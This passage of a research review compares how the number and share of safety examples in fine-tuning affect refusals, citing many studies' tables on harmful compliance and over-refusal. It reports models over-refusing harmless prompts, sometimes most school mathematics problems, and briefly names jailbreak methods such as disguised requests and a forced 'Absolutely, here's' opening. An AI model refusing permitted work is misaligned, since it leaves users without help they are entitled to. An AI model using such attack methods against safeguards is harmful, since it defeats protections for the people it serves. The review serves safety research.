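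In and colleagues then built a training set of 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Each example includes a one-sentence judgment of harm in the chain of thought, before the model works on the request. They report that this reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal more than earlier methods did.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis more precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They looked for the shortest program that gets a model to a given score on a task. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or extra weights, but the model's own weights don't count toward the program's length. If a very short program is enough, the model must already contain most of what the task requires.

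On school mathematics problems, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), which is far too little information to teach a model arithmetic, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. But getting the best score from a pretrained model often required megabytes of program, and sometimes gigabytes. For models that had been through their developers' full post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference.

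Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a task can be easy to do well but still take a lot of information to do as well as possible. They didn't test refusal, but the same could be true of it: a hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse openly harmful requests, while harder cases may take many more.

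### Where selection falls short

The hypothesis explains why so few examples can work, but not why LIMA failed on implicit intent. If the 13 refusals had selected a general tendency to avoid helping with harm, that tendency should have extended to requests with a hidden harmful purpose. The model may have been unable to recognize the purpose, in which case the examples had nothing to select. It may also have recognized the purpose but learned from the examples to refuse only openly harmful wording. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask the model whether the prompts it failed on were harmful, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

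Training on more refusals doesn't fully solve the problem. After training on 500 requests paired with refusals, the three models in the table from An and colleagues refused 94% to 100% of the blunt requests in the AdvBench test. They refused only 57% to 82% of the requests in HarmBench, some of which come with a passage of context.

STAR-1 did better on disguised requests. The five models trained on it gave safe responses to between 85% and 94% of prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarially worded requests, up from 50% to 60% before training. Much of this gain depended on the written reasoning in the training examples. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the same 1,000 examples, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 87.6% to 66.4%. On the more direct StrongREJECT requests, it fell only from 99.0% to 88.8%. Examples that include reasoning about a request's purpose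 seem to help a model handle hidden intent better than bare refusals do. But removing the reasoning also removes the format these models normally use, which may account for some of the drop.

### Refusals by base models

Fine-tuning can select refusal only if the base model can already refuse, and many can. The base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 decline some harmful requests before any chat training when the prompt is formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. A refusal is a plausible continuation of such a prompt because an assistant would often decline a harmful request.

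Recent base models' training data also includes chatbot text. Chatbot transcripts have spread across the web since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and some developers now add instruction data before fine-tuning, as in Olmo 3's midtraining. This text includes polished refusals, which probably makes them easier to elicit with a few examples. The original LLaMA models, whose training data predates ChatGPT, can also refuse, but their refusals tend to be short and blunt, and often amount to saying that the model doesn't know how to help.

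LIMA began as one of these LLaMA models, so its 13 refusals may explain fewer of its safe answers than they seem to. The models that An and colleagues used all came out after ChatGPT. Even with no added refusals, they refused 19% to 40% of harmful requests, although LIMA's own 13 refusals and some confused replies contribute to those figures. An and colleagues repeated their core test on OLMo-7B, whose developers report that its pretraining data included no text in the chat format used for the test. That rules out direct training on the format, but the model could still have learned from chatbot answers copied onto ordinary web pages.

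## Adding more safety examples to a fixed general set

In most of the small training sets just described, refusals made up a large part of the data or were mixed with little general data. Developers usually add safety examples to a much larger general set, so they need to know how many to add. The most direct test is to train a series of models on the same general set, each with more safety examples than the last.

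### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

Most later work builds on an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, who were concerned about open models trained only to be helpful. When they trained LLaMA-7B on Alpaca alone and gave it malicious instructions, 44 of the first 50 responses were unsafe.

They built their own safety set from questions rewritten as instructions, because existing collections contained few proper refusals. In one published conversation, a user asks when to rob a convenience store, and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with stealing from convenience stores. A chat model trained partly on such data often answered malicious instructions by asking the user to rephrase.

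Bianchi and colleagues added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples from their own set to the 20,000 Alpaca instructions. The results were very similar for LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B.

To measure harm, they trained a small model to score responses from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very toxic), using ratings that paid workers had given to earlier conversations. Because those conversations were all attempts to provoke a chatbot, the model also rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful. The pattern of results held when they trained a second version with 2,000 harmless examples added, and when they scored responses with OpenAI's moderation tool instead.

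Harm scores began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. General ability barely changed, as these results for LLaMA-7B show:

| Safety examples | Safety share | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9 | 34.2 | 79.7 | 31.2 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
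| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

The first three tests measure accuracy on short questions. AlpacaEval is the percentage of answers that ChatGPT rated above those of an older OpenAI model, and its variations are within the margin of error. Bianchi and colleagues note that Meta had similarly found little loss of helpfulness when it added safety data to Llama 2's training.

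These four tests would not detect over-refusal, because they contain few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave an overcautious response more than half the time. With only 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of one-half is about 36% to 64%, but the rate also rose as the safety set grew. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the safety set had too few examples resembling those in XSTest. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a study of how to choose safety examples for fine-tuning, also found that safety gains shrank and over-refusal rose as the number of examples grew.

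### The form of the request

The safety examples worked best on requests in the same form. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on provocative questions and others on the same questions rewritten as instructions. For example, a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. The models trained on questions complied with malicious instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Training on an even mix of the two worked about as well as training on instructions alone.

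They also turned some of the test instructions into opinion questions by starting them with "Do you think that". Even the model with no added safety examples usually answered these safely. A model would disagree when asked whether violence against women is a migrants' issue, but would often write a reason why it is one when told to. A developer who tested only with opinion questions could conclude that this model needed no safety training.

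The gap is larger between text and images. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that accepts both, on the text-only safety set from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. The model then refused every plainly worded harmful request in AdvBench, but it still answered 85% of harmful instructions about harmless images, down from 87%. Fine-tuning on VLGuard, a safety set with images that Zong and colleagues built, reduced this to 0.9%.

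A change of topic mattered much less. Zong and colleagues removed all privacy examples from a 500-image version of VLGuard, and the model trained on the rest still refused every privacy-related harmful image in their test. The model seems to have learned a general idea of harm that it could apply to new topics in a familiar format. The number of examples a developer needs may therefore depend more on how many formats they must cover than on how many topics.

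### Refusals already in the general data

In these experiments, "zero safety examples" means the researchers added none. The general data may already contain some, especially if its answers came from a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, including its refusals. Bianchi and colleagues note that Vicuna, a model trained on ShareGPT, inherited some of ChatGPT's safety behavior. Zong and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna complied with only 3.3% of AdvBench requests. It also refused 26% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so it may have inherited some over-refusal too. Guanaco, trained on volunteers' conversations from the Open Assistant project, gave 24 unsafe responses to 50 malicious instructions, while Alpaca gave 44 to the same instructions. Bianchi and colleagues infer that Open Assistant's data contains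 some safety examples.

Removing the refusals from a general set shows their effect more clearly. WildJailbreak's developers planned to combine their 262,000 safety examples with the Tülu 2 mix, a general set of about 300,000 examples. They noticed that some answers in the mix began with a refusal and then complied anyway. To keep the model from learning this contradiction, they used keywords to find and remove every answer that contained a refusal. They then trained Llama-2-7B on the original mix, on the filtered mix, and on the filtered mix with 200,000 WildJailbreak examples added.

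| Test | Original mix | Refusals removed | Refusals removed, WildJailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | 20.8% | 59.1% | 3.1% |
| Toxic text about social groups (ToxiGen) | 3.3% | 65.9% | 0.2% |
| Disguised harmful requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 60.4% | 71.0% | 1.7% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 9.6% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Without the refusals in this "general" set, the model gave well over twice as many harmful answers on HarmBench. WildJailbreak reduced harmful answers on that test by 56 percentage points compared with the filtered mix. A researcher who used the original mix as a baseline would have credited it with a reduction of only about 18 points.

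Uncounted refusals in the general set also distort the measured effect of adding safety examples. Suppose 1% of a 20,000-example general set are refusals. Adding 100 safety examples would increase refusals from 200 to 300, rather than from zero to 100. If most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred refusals, researchers would see little improvement and might wrongly conclude that safety examples don't help. In Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, the high rate of unsafe responses without added safety examples suggests that Alpaca contained few effective refusals.

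General data can also contain examples of harmful compliance. Zong and colleagues searched LLaVA's ordinary training data with a safety classifier and found 247 unsafe entries. They removed these entries and retrained a 7-billion-parameter version with LoRA, which reduced its compliance on AdvBench from 10.6% to 6.0%.

### When more examples stop helping

In their own sweep, Zong and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained LLaVA model on a constant amount of general data and 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. A small number of safety examples was enough to stop the model from complying with plainly worded harmful requests. Larger numbers kept improving its resistance to a simple attack, an instruction to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's". The model continued to answer most of XSTest's harmless prompts at every number of safety examples.

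This last result differs from that of Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, and the content of VLGuard may explain the difference. The full training set has about 3,000 request-and-answer pairs for 2,000 images. Each of its 1,023 harmless images comes with both a harmful instruction and a harmless one, so about a third of the pairs teach the model to answer. General data also helped. LLaVA answered 41.6% of the harmless prompts when Zong and colleagues trained it on VLGuard alone, and 80.8% when they included 5,000 general examples.

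LLaVA was also built on Vicuna, and its ordinary training data included ShareGPT, so it had learned from many refusals before this experiment. This may be one reason so few new examples were enough.

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared more closely spaced dataset sizes to decide how large to make their own safety set. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Then, in a separate stage, they trained copies of that model on 600 to 1,800 examples from TRIDENT-Edge, a larger safety set. They tested each copy on 2,000 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that looked harmful.

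| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

The number of unsafe answers fell by 41, from 55 to 14, and had already fallen by 35 at 1,000 examples. The sweep starts at 600, so it doesn't show the effect of the first few hundred. The harmful test requests also came from TRIDENT-Edge, and requests from another source would probably have been harder.

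Over-refusal looks steady at about 12%, but this figure depends heavily on the test. In another of their experiments, a model trained on 2,400 random TRIDENT-Edge examples refused 56% of XSTest's harmless prompts. That experiment used a higher learning rate, which may also have contributed. The sweep is therefore weak evidence that adding safety examples leaves over-refusal unchanged.

The other experiment extends the comparison to much larger sets. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same Alpaca-trained model on either a whole safety set or 2,400 random examples from it. The table gives averages over several safety and over-refusal tests.

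| Safety set | 2,400 examples: unsafe / over-refusal | Full set: unsafe / over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 2.3% / 52.1% | 2.0% / 49.2% |
| TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | 3.1% / 47.8% | 2.5% / 50.7% |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | 17.7% / 36.8% | 10.8% / 28.5% |

Training on eight to eleven times as many examples from each of the two TRIDENT sets barely changed either measure. Over-refusal was already severe at 2,400 examples and remained so. Both measures improved with WildJailbreak, but the increase in data was more than 100-fold. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Qwen model, the full WildJailbreak set reduced over-refusal but not unsafe answers.

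A model may have more to learn from WildJailbreak because it contains four kinds of request. One kind is plainly harmful, and another hides the harm in a long story or a set of false instructions. The other two are harmless requests that resemble these, paired with helpful answers.

WildJailbreak's developers mixed increasing numbers of its examples into a fixed set of 150,000 general examples from which they had removed refusals. The first 2,000 greatly improved safety, but the model needed up to 60,000 to score above 95% on a measure that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Going from 2,000 to 60,000 raised the share of safety examples in the training data from 1.3% to 28.6%.

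These results are consistent with the much smaller numbers of safety examples in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, which tested only direct requests. A model trained on WildJailbreak's direct requests alone answered 1.9% of the plain harmful requests in HarmBench, but 57.5% of WildJailbreak's disguised ones. Zong and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern with their added-phrase attack. A few hundred examples can therefore be enough to make a model refuse direct requests, while it still answers most disguised ones.

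### Choosing better examples

Li and colleagues also tried to get more from a small number of examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, such as one that responds to text about biological weapons. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on safety prompts than on Alpaca prompts. They repeatedly chose the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. Dividing by length kept the method from choosing mostly long prompts.

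In a test with 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core, this method reduced unsafe answers to one benchmark's disguised requests to 10.0%, compared with 19.7% for a random selection. The absolute difference was much smaller on the benchmark's simple requests, where the rates were 2.2% with this method and 3.5% with a random selection.

Their final dataset, called LIS, has 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. To make the harmless half, one model kept rewriting a prompt until a safety classifier flagged it and a second model judged it harmless. Li and colleagues compared LIS with sets of the same size that contained only one kind of request:

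| 2,400 training examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| All harmless requests | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests cut over-refusal in half but doubled the rate of unsafe answers, an increase of 2.3 percentage points. That may be a good trade for a general assistant.

### What the refusals contain

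Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that over-refusal depends strongly on how the training refusals are worded. They took examples from the safety set in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, where most answers apologize and decline before giving a reason. They made one version with only the refusal and another with only the reason. For a request about counterfeiting, the reason-only answer explains that counterfeiting money is illegal and has serious consequences, but never says the model won't help.

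The paper's main experiments used 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples. Others used 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. In the table of Llama-3.1-8B results below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model properly answered. The second is the percentage of MaliciousInstruct requests it complied with.

| Safety examples | Refusal only | Reason only | Refusal, then reason |
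|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 / 2 | 71 / 6 | 39 / 2 |
| 512 | 32 / 0 | 75 / 4 | 37 / 1 |
| 1,024 | 24 / 0 | 71 / 1 | 36 / 2 |
| 2,048 | 16 / 0 | 70 / 0 | 35 / 1 |

(The published results for 1,024 bare refusals are identical for Llama and Qwen on every measure. One row may be a copying error, but the trend doesn't depend on it.)

When the safety examples were bare refusals, increasing their number from 256 to 2,048 reduced the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 48% to 16%, even though it already complied with almost no harmful prompts. When the examples gave only reasons, the share stayed at about 70%. The result was less clear for the other three models, whose reason-only versions answered 7 to 11 percentage points fewer harmless prompts after the same increase, though still far more than the other versions.

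Llama was slightly less safe at first when trained on reason-only answers. With 256 examples, it complied with 6% of malicious requests, compared with 2% for the other versions. On four tests that included disguised requests, however, the reason-only version complied with 20% of requests on average, about the same as the 21% for the version with both parts.

Reasons shortened to one sentence worked about as well, so length doesn't explain the advantage. The fixed opening seems to be a large part of the problem. When Kim and Kim began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 71%. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, yet it lowered the rate nearly as much as a fixed refusal did, which brought it to 39%. Using 15 differently worded refusals before the reasons instead raised the rate to 55%.

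A likely explanation is that a fixed opening lets the model commit to a cautious answer based on a few alarming words. Kim and Kim tested this by adding refusal statements only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, down from 88%, and its answers to most other prompts changed little. The evidence for "money" is weaker, because the rate for money prompts fell from 60% to 36% but also fell to 42% when Kim and Kim attached the refusals to any of the other words.

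If a fixed opening encourages hasty refusals, making the model consider the request first should help. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Think Before Refusal* by fine-tuning 15 base models, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 Alpaca examples and 200 safety examples. They placed a short reflection on the request before each refusal. With reflections written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 64% without reflections. It complied with 1% of malicious instructions in both cases. Reflections written by the base models also helped, but less.

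Si and colleagues then varied how many of the 200 safety examples included a reflection, from none to all. As more examples included one, over-refusal in Llama-2-7B fell with no loss of safety. The number of safety examples and their share of the training data stayed fixed, so neither can explain the improvement. Similarly, Kim and Kim found that moving the refusal statement from the start of the answer to the end increased the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 39% to 60%.

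This gives another possible explanation for the over-refusal in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. Most of its safety examples open with a refusal, so adding more of them may also have made the model more likely to open its responses that way.

### Number or share?

The first few hundred safety examples usually produce most of the improvement on direct harmful requests, but these experiments can't show whether this is due to the number of safety examples or their share of the training data. In Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, for example, the two rose almost proportionally.

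The sweep by Li and colleagues is a partial exception. Its second stage contained only safety examples, so the safety share was always 100%. The improvement still leveled off after about 1,000 examples, which shows that it can level off without any change in share. But the number of weight updates tripled, from 150 to 450, so the cause could be more training rather than more varied examples. The sweep also doesn't test dilution, because that stage had no general data.

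Zong and colleagues provide some evidence that a very small share of safety data can be enough. They added VLGuard to LLaVA's entire original instruction data, where it made up only 0.3% of the total. Compliance with harmful instructions about harmless images fell from 87% to 0.9%. This share is smaller than the lowest in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, where 100 examples only began to reduce harm, but VLGuard has about 3,000 pairs. This suggests that the number of safety examples matters more than their share. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because LLaVA had already learned from ShareGPT's refusals and VLGuard's test requests closely resemble its training requests.

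Over-refusal may depend more on the share of safety examples in the training data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* expanded its set of refusals, which increased over-refusal. It then added enough general data to restore the earlier proportion, and most of the problem went away. Kim and Kim's reason-only results show that a rising safety share doesn't have to cause over-refusal, at least in Llama. If they kept the general set at 1,024 examples throughout their sweep, the safety share rose from 20% to 67% while the rate of answers to harmless prompts barely changed.

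Bianchi and colleagues describe their result both as adding 3% safety examples and as adding a few hundred, which are about the same for their 20,000 general examples. But to match their 500-example run, a developer with 1 million general examples would need 500 safety examples if the number is what matters, and 25,000 if the share is.

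## Changing the amount of general data around a fixed safety set

A more direct test is to keep the safety set fixed and vary the amount of general data. If only the number of safety examples matters, adding general data should not change the model's refusals. If their share of the training data matters, the same safety examples should have less effect as the general set grows.

### Four thousand safety examples in a growing mix

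*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* combined 4,000 disguised harmful requests, each paired with a safe response, with 4,000 to 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction set. The general data increased in steps of 4,000, which lowered the safety share from 50% to 17%. The paper used each mixture to fine-tune all the weights of models that their developers had already trained for chat.

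Increasing the amount of general data preserved more of the models' general ability but reduced the gain in safety. The number of safety examples stayed the same, so it can't account for the smaller gain.

The table below compares a model trained on the 12,000-example mix with two trained only on the safety examples, one of them using LoRA. The SG-Bench and WildJailbreak columns give attack success rates for disguised harmful requests. MT-Bench scores general answers out of 10, and MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

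| Model and training | WildJailbreak | SG-Bench | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.1% | 36.6% | 7.65 | 70.4% |
| Safety only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.64 | 67.2% |
| Safety and general | 16.3% | 2.3% | 6.80 | 68.8% |
| Safety only, LoRA | 7.8% | 0.9% | 7.64 | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.43 | 54.5% |
| Safety only | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6.06 | 9.3% |
| Safety and general | 15.3% | 3.2% | 7.10 | 63.4% |
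| Safety only, LoRA | 0.5% | 0.1% | 7.31 | 53.5% |
| Mistral-7B, before | 56.7% | 60.6% | 6.55 | 56.8% |
| Safety only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.08 | 6.3% |
| Safety and general | 29.4% | 5.2% | 5.83 | 55.5% |
| Safety only, LoRA | 7.2% | 0.1% | 6.20 | 53.4% |

The general data reduced safety mostly on WildJailbreak, where Llama kept only 3 points of an 18-point gain. Llama still resisted most SG-Bench attacks, perhaps because they are closer to the attacks in the safety set, so the diluted training still covered them.

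Indiscriminate refusal accounted for part of the safety that the models seemed to lose when general data was added. After training on safety data alone, Llama scored 9.3% on MMLU and Mistral 6.3%, while guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Such low scores suggest that the models were failing to answer, and when the researchers read the outputs, they found frequent refusals of harmless instructions.

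The choice of general data mattered too. Of three general sets, LIMA gave the largest safety gain and the largest loss of ability, while OpenOrca gave the smallest of each. But LIMA has only 1,000 examples, so the LIMA models may simply have trained on less general data.

With LoRA, the models kept most of their ability without any general data. The researchers' explanation is that LoRA's changes were largely at right angles to the directions along which each original weight matrix acts most strongly, so they interfered less with what the model could already do. In all three models, LoRA with only safety data did better on both attack tests and on MT-Bench than full-weight training with mixed data. LoRA may therefore replace general data in protecting ability, but these results don't show that it also prevents over-refusal, because none of the tests consists of harmless requests that resemble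 harmful ones.

### Manacá's scan of the general share

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* measured over-refusal directly. The study first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 291,223 general instruction examples. The safety stage used LoRA with 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, plus enough general data to make up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60% of the mix. The study ran training separately for each share and tested each resulting model on 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests.

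| General share | General examples | Refusals as share of mix | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 200 | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 (32.4%) |
| 30% | about 780 | 59% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 (14.7%) |
| 40% | about 1,210 | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 (8.8%) |
| 50% | about 1,820 | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 (5.9%) |
| 60% | about 2,730 | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

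(The counts follow from the published percentages, and the over-refusal figure for 30% from a combined score that the developers report.)

Over-refusal probably fell between 10% general data, with 11 of 34 requests refused, and 50%, with 2 of 34. The 95% confidence intervals, about 19% to 49% and 2% to 19%, barely overlap. The rise at 60% is a difference of two requests, which could easily be chance. The decline in safety is just as uncertain, because it is also a difference of one or two requests, and even a score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 81%. With only one run at each share, ordinary variation between training runs could also change any of these results.

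The developers acknowledge these limits and call the result exploratory. They still describe 40% to 50% as the best range and recommend 40%, based on the harmonic mean of the safety rate and the rate of answering harmless requests. By this measure, 60% general data scores 90.9, slightly higher than the 90.7 for 50%, so the scan provides little evidence that 60% is too much.

The number of weight updates is another complication. Each run lasted three epochs, and the 60% mix was more than twice as large as the 10% mix, so the model received more than twice as many updates on it. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) notes the same problem in its own sweep of dataset sizes, which it says measures practical scaling under a fixed recipe rather than the effect of data quantity alone.

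Before the scan, the developers had adjusted the mix by trial and error over three rounds:

| Round | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | General share | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 50.2% | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

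(The developers give the general share in v3 as 48.7%, but their counts work out to 50.2%.)

Adding 1,500 general examples in v3 cut refusals of harmless requests from 17 to 8, but the model still refused some requests about how to help a friend in crisis. For v4, the developers added 135 helpful answers, partly by repeating good answers about crises, and refusals of harmless requests fell to 4. These targeted examples may have reduced refusals far more per example than the general data did, though the drop from v3 to v4 is again only four requests.

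The developers then tested v4 on larger sets, where it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. Their automatic check counted six of the harmful requests as not refused, but a manual review found only one real failure among them. These results are good evidence that v4 works well, but the developers didn't repeat the larger test at the other shares, so the shape of the curve is still uncertain.

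### General data in preference training

The Manacá team tried preference training with DPO three times before turning to SFT on refusals, and all three attempts failed. In one attempt, on the first-generation model, they paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers. By the end of training, the model favored the refusal in almost every training pair, but it refused 0 of 16 held-out harmful requests.

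The training scores explain how both can be true. DPO assigns each answer a reward of

β log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new and p_old are the answer's probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. The team set β to 0.1, and the average reward for refusals reached 0.85. The average log ratio was therefore 8.5, which means that a typical refusal had become about 5,000 times more likely. But if a particular refusal started with a probability of one in a billion, it would still have only about one chance in 200,000. DPO's training accuracy depends on how the two answers' probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, and a model with a strong habit of complying can score perfectly while almost never starting a refusal. SFT on refusals avoids this problem because it keeps pushing the refusal's own probability toward 1.

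Preference training works better on models that already refuse most harmful requests. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. They built the Egida dataset from 2,949 dangerous requests, which they expanded to 61,830 by adding disguised versions. Each training pair contained a safe response and an unsafe one from the model being trained. For three of the four models, the first 2,000 pairs produced most of the improvement.

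Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also mixed these safety pairs with general preference data, which made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the total. Every mix with general data left the model less safe than training on safety pairs alone. This is expected when the total is fixed, because general pairs replace safety pairs. But the mixes with general data also did worse when the results were plotted against the number of safety pairs. General data therefore seems to have weakened the effect of the safety pairs as well as replacing some of them.

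They recommend leaving general data out, but this experiment measured only attack success. In their main experiments, which used no general pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama refused over 20% of the harmless prompts in the OR-Bench test after training on nearly 4,000 safety pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama refused 35% of them, and 70% of a harder subset, after training on 50,000 safety pairs. General pairs might have reduced this over-refusal, which would be a reason to include them.

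*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found a similar loss of safety with DPO. Training on safety pairs alone cut Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 18.3% to 6.5%. With 12,000 general pairs added, the rate was 21.2%, higher than before DPO.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) report a more favorable result in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six languages on mixes with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. The 0% mix had about 60,000 general examples, and the 100% mix had 5,457 safety examples. The 15% mix had 35,457 examples in total, which implies the same 5,457 safety examples and 30,000 general ones. Comparing the 15% and 100% mixes therefore isolates the effect of adding general data, whereas the 0% and 15% mixes differ in the amounts of both safety and general data.

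With the 15% mix, SFT reduced harmful responses by 56.6% compared with the starting model, and SFT followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7%. General answers also improved, beating the starting model's in 67.4% and 71% of comparisons. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that safety and general performance don't have to conflict. The 15% mix did improve both over the starting model, but the general data could still have reduced safety relative to the 100% mix.

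This study used GPT-4 as the judge, which was more lenient than human annotators. On a sample of responses from the SFT model, GPT-4 rated 11.2% as harmful and the annotators rated 25.6%. The annotators' ratings also showed a large improvement, from 56.7% harmful before training to 25.6% after.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Ordinary general data contains few lookalikes, the harmless requests resembling harmful ones that reduced over-refusal in STAR-1 and LIS.

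Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested lookalikes on two Llama chat models. They gave each model 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 responses per request. They kept the requests that sometimes but not always produced harmful responses, and paired each with one of the model's own safe responses. Each model's training set was the hardest half of these pairs, about 1,200.

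In another version, they followed each harmful request with one lookalike, which used the same kinds of role-play and elaborate framing but asked for nothing harmful. The harmful requests and their order stayed the same, so safety examples fell from 100% to 50% of the data without changing in number.

The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, followed by the percentages of lookalikes and plain harmless requests that each model refused.

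| Training data | 8B model: attack success / lookalikes refused / plain refused | 3B model: attack success / lookalikes refused / plain refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 / 22.4 / 4.5 | 20.1 / 14.3 / 5.1 |
| Plain harmless requests only | 12.8 / 32.4 / 4.7 | 11.8 / 17.6 / 4.1 |
| Harmful requests only | 2.1 / 83.8 / 32.0 | 1.1 / 90.0 / 55.1 |
| Harmful requests and lookalikes | 5.1 / 49.0 / 14.3 | 3.4 / 66.2 / 19.0 |

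The lookalikes reduced refusals of both kinds of harmless request, though over-refusal remained far above its original level. Attack success rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The choice of harmful requests also affected the balance between over-refusal and attack success. When Gupta and colleagues used a random half of the harmful requests with the 8-billion-parameter model, it refused only 30.0% of the lookalikes, but attack success was 7.9%.

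The experiment used plain harmless requests only as a separate training control, never mixed with the harmful ones, so it can't show whether 1,200 ordinary examples would have helped as much as 1,200 lookalikes.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) did compare the two in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They argue that models learn to associate the harmless parts of a harmful request with refusal. One of their examples is a request for instructions on breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents. A model trained to refuse it may also learn to refuse questions about filing cabinets. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests into harmless ones that kept the harmless parts, such as a request about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet legally.

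They then trained an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B on the harmful requests with either 248 of these rewrites or about 22,000 Alpaca examples.

| Harmless training data | School mathematics refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Everyday requests refused (Koala) | Attack success (SorryBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 16.8% | 5.0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 Alpaca examples | 95.8% | 99.9% | 57.2% | 1.4% |
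| 248 rewrites | 1.0% | 59.2% | 21.1% | 8.0% |

A model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers refused nearly every school mathematics problem, which is surprising because far fewer general examples sharply reduced over-refusal in Manacá. Xue and colleagues weighted the harmful and harmless losses separately, so the Alpaca examples may have had much less influence than their number suggests. The result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary data doesn't help.

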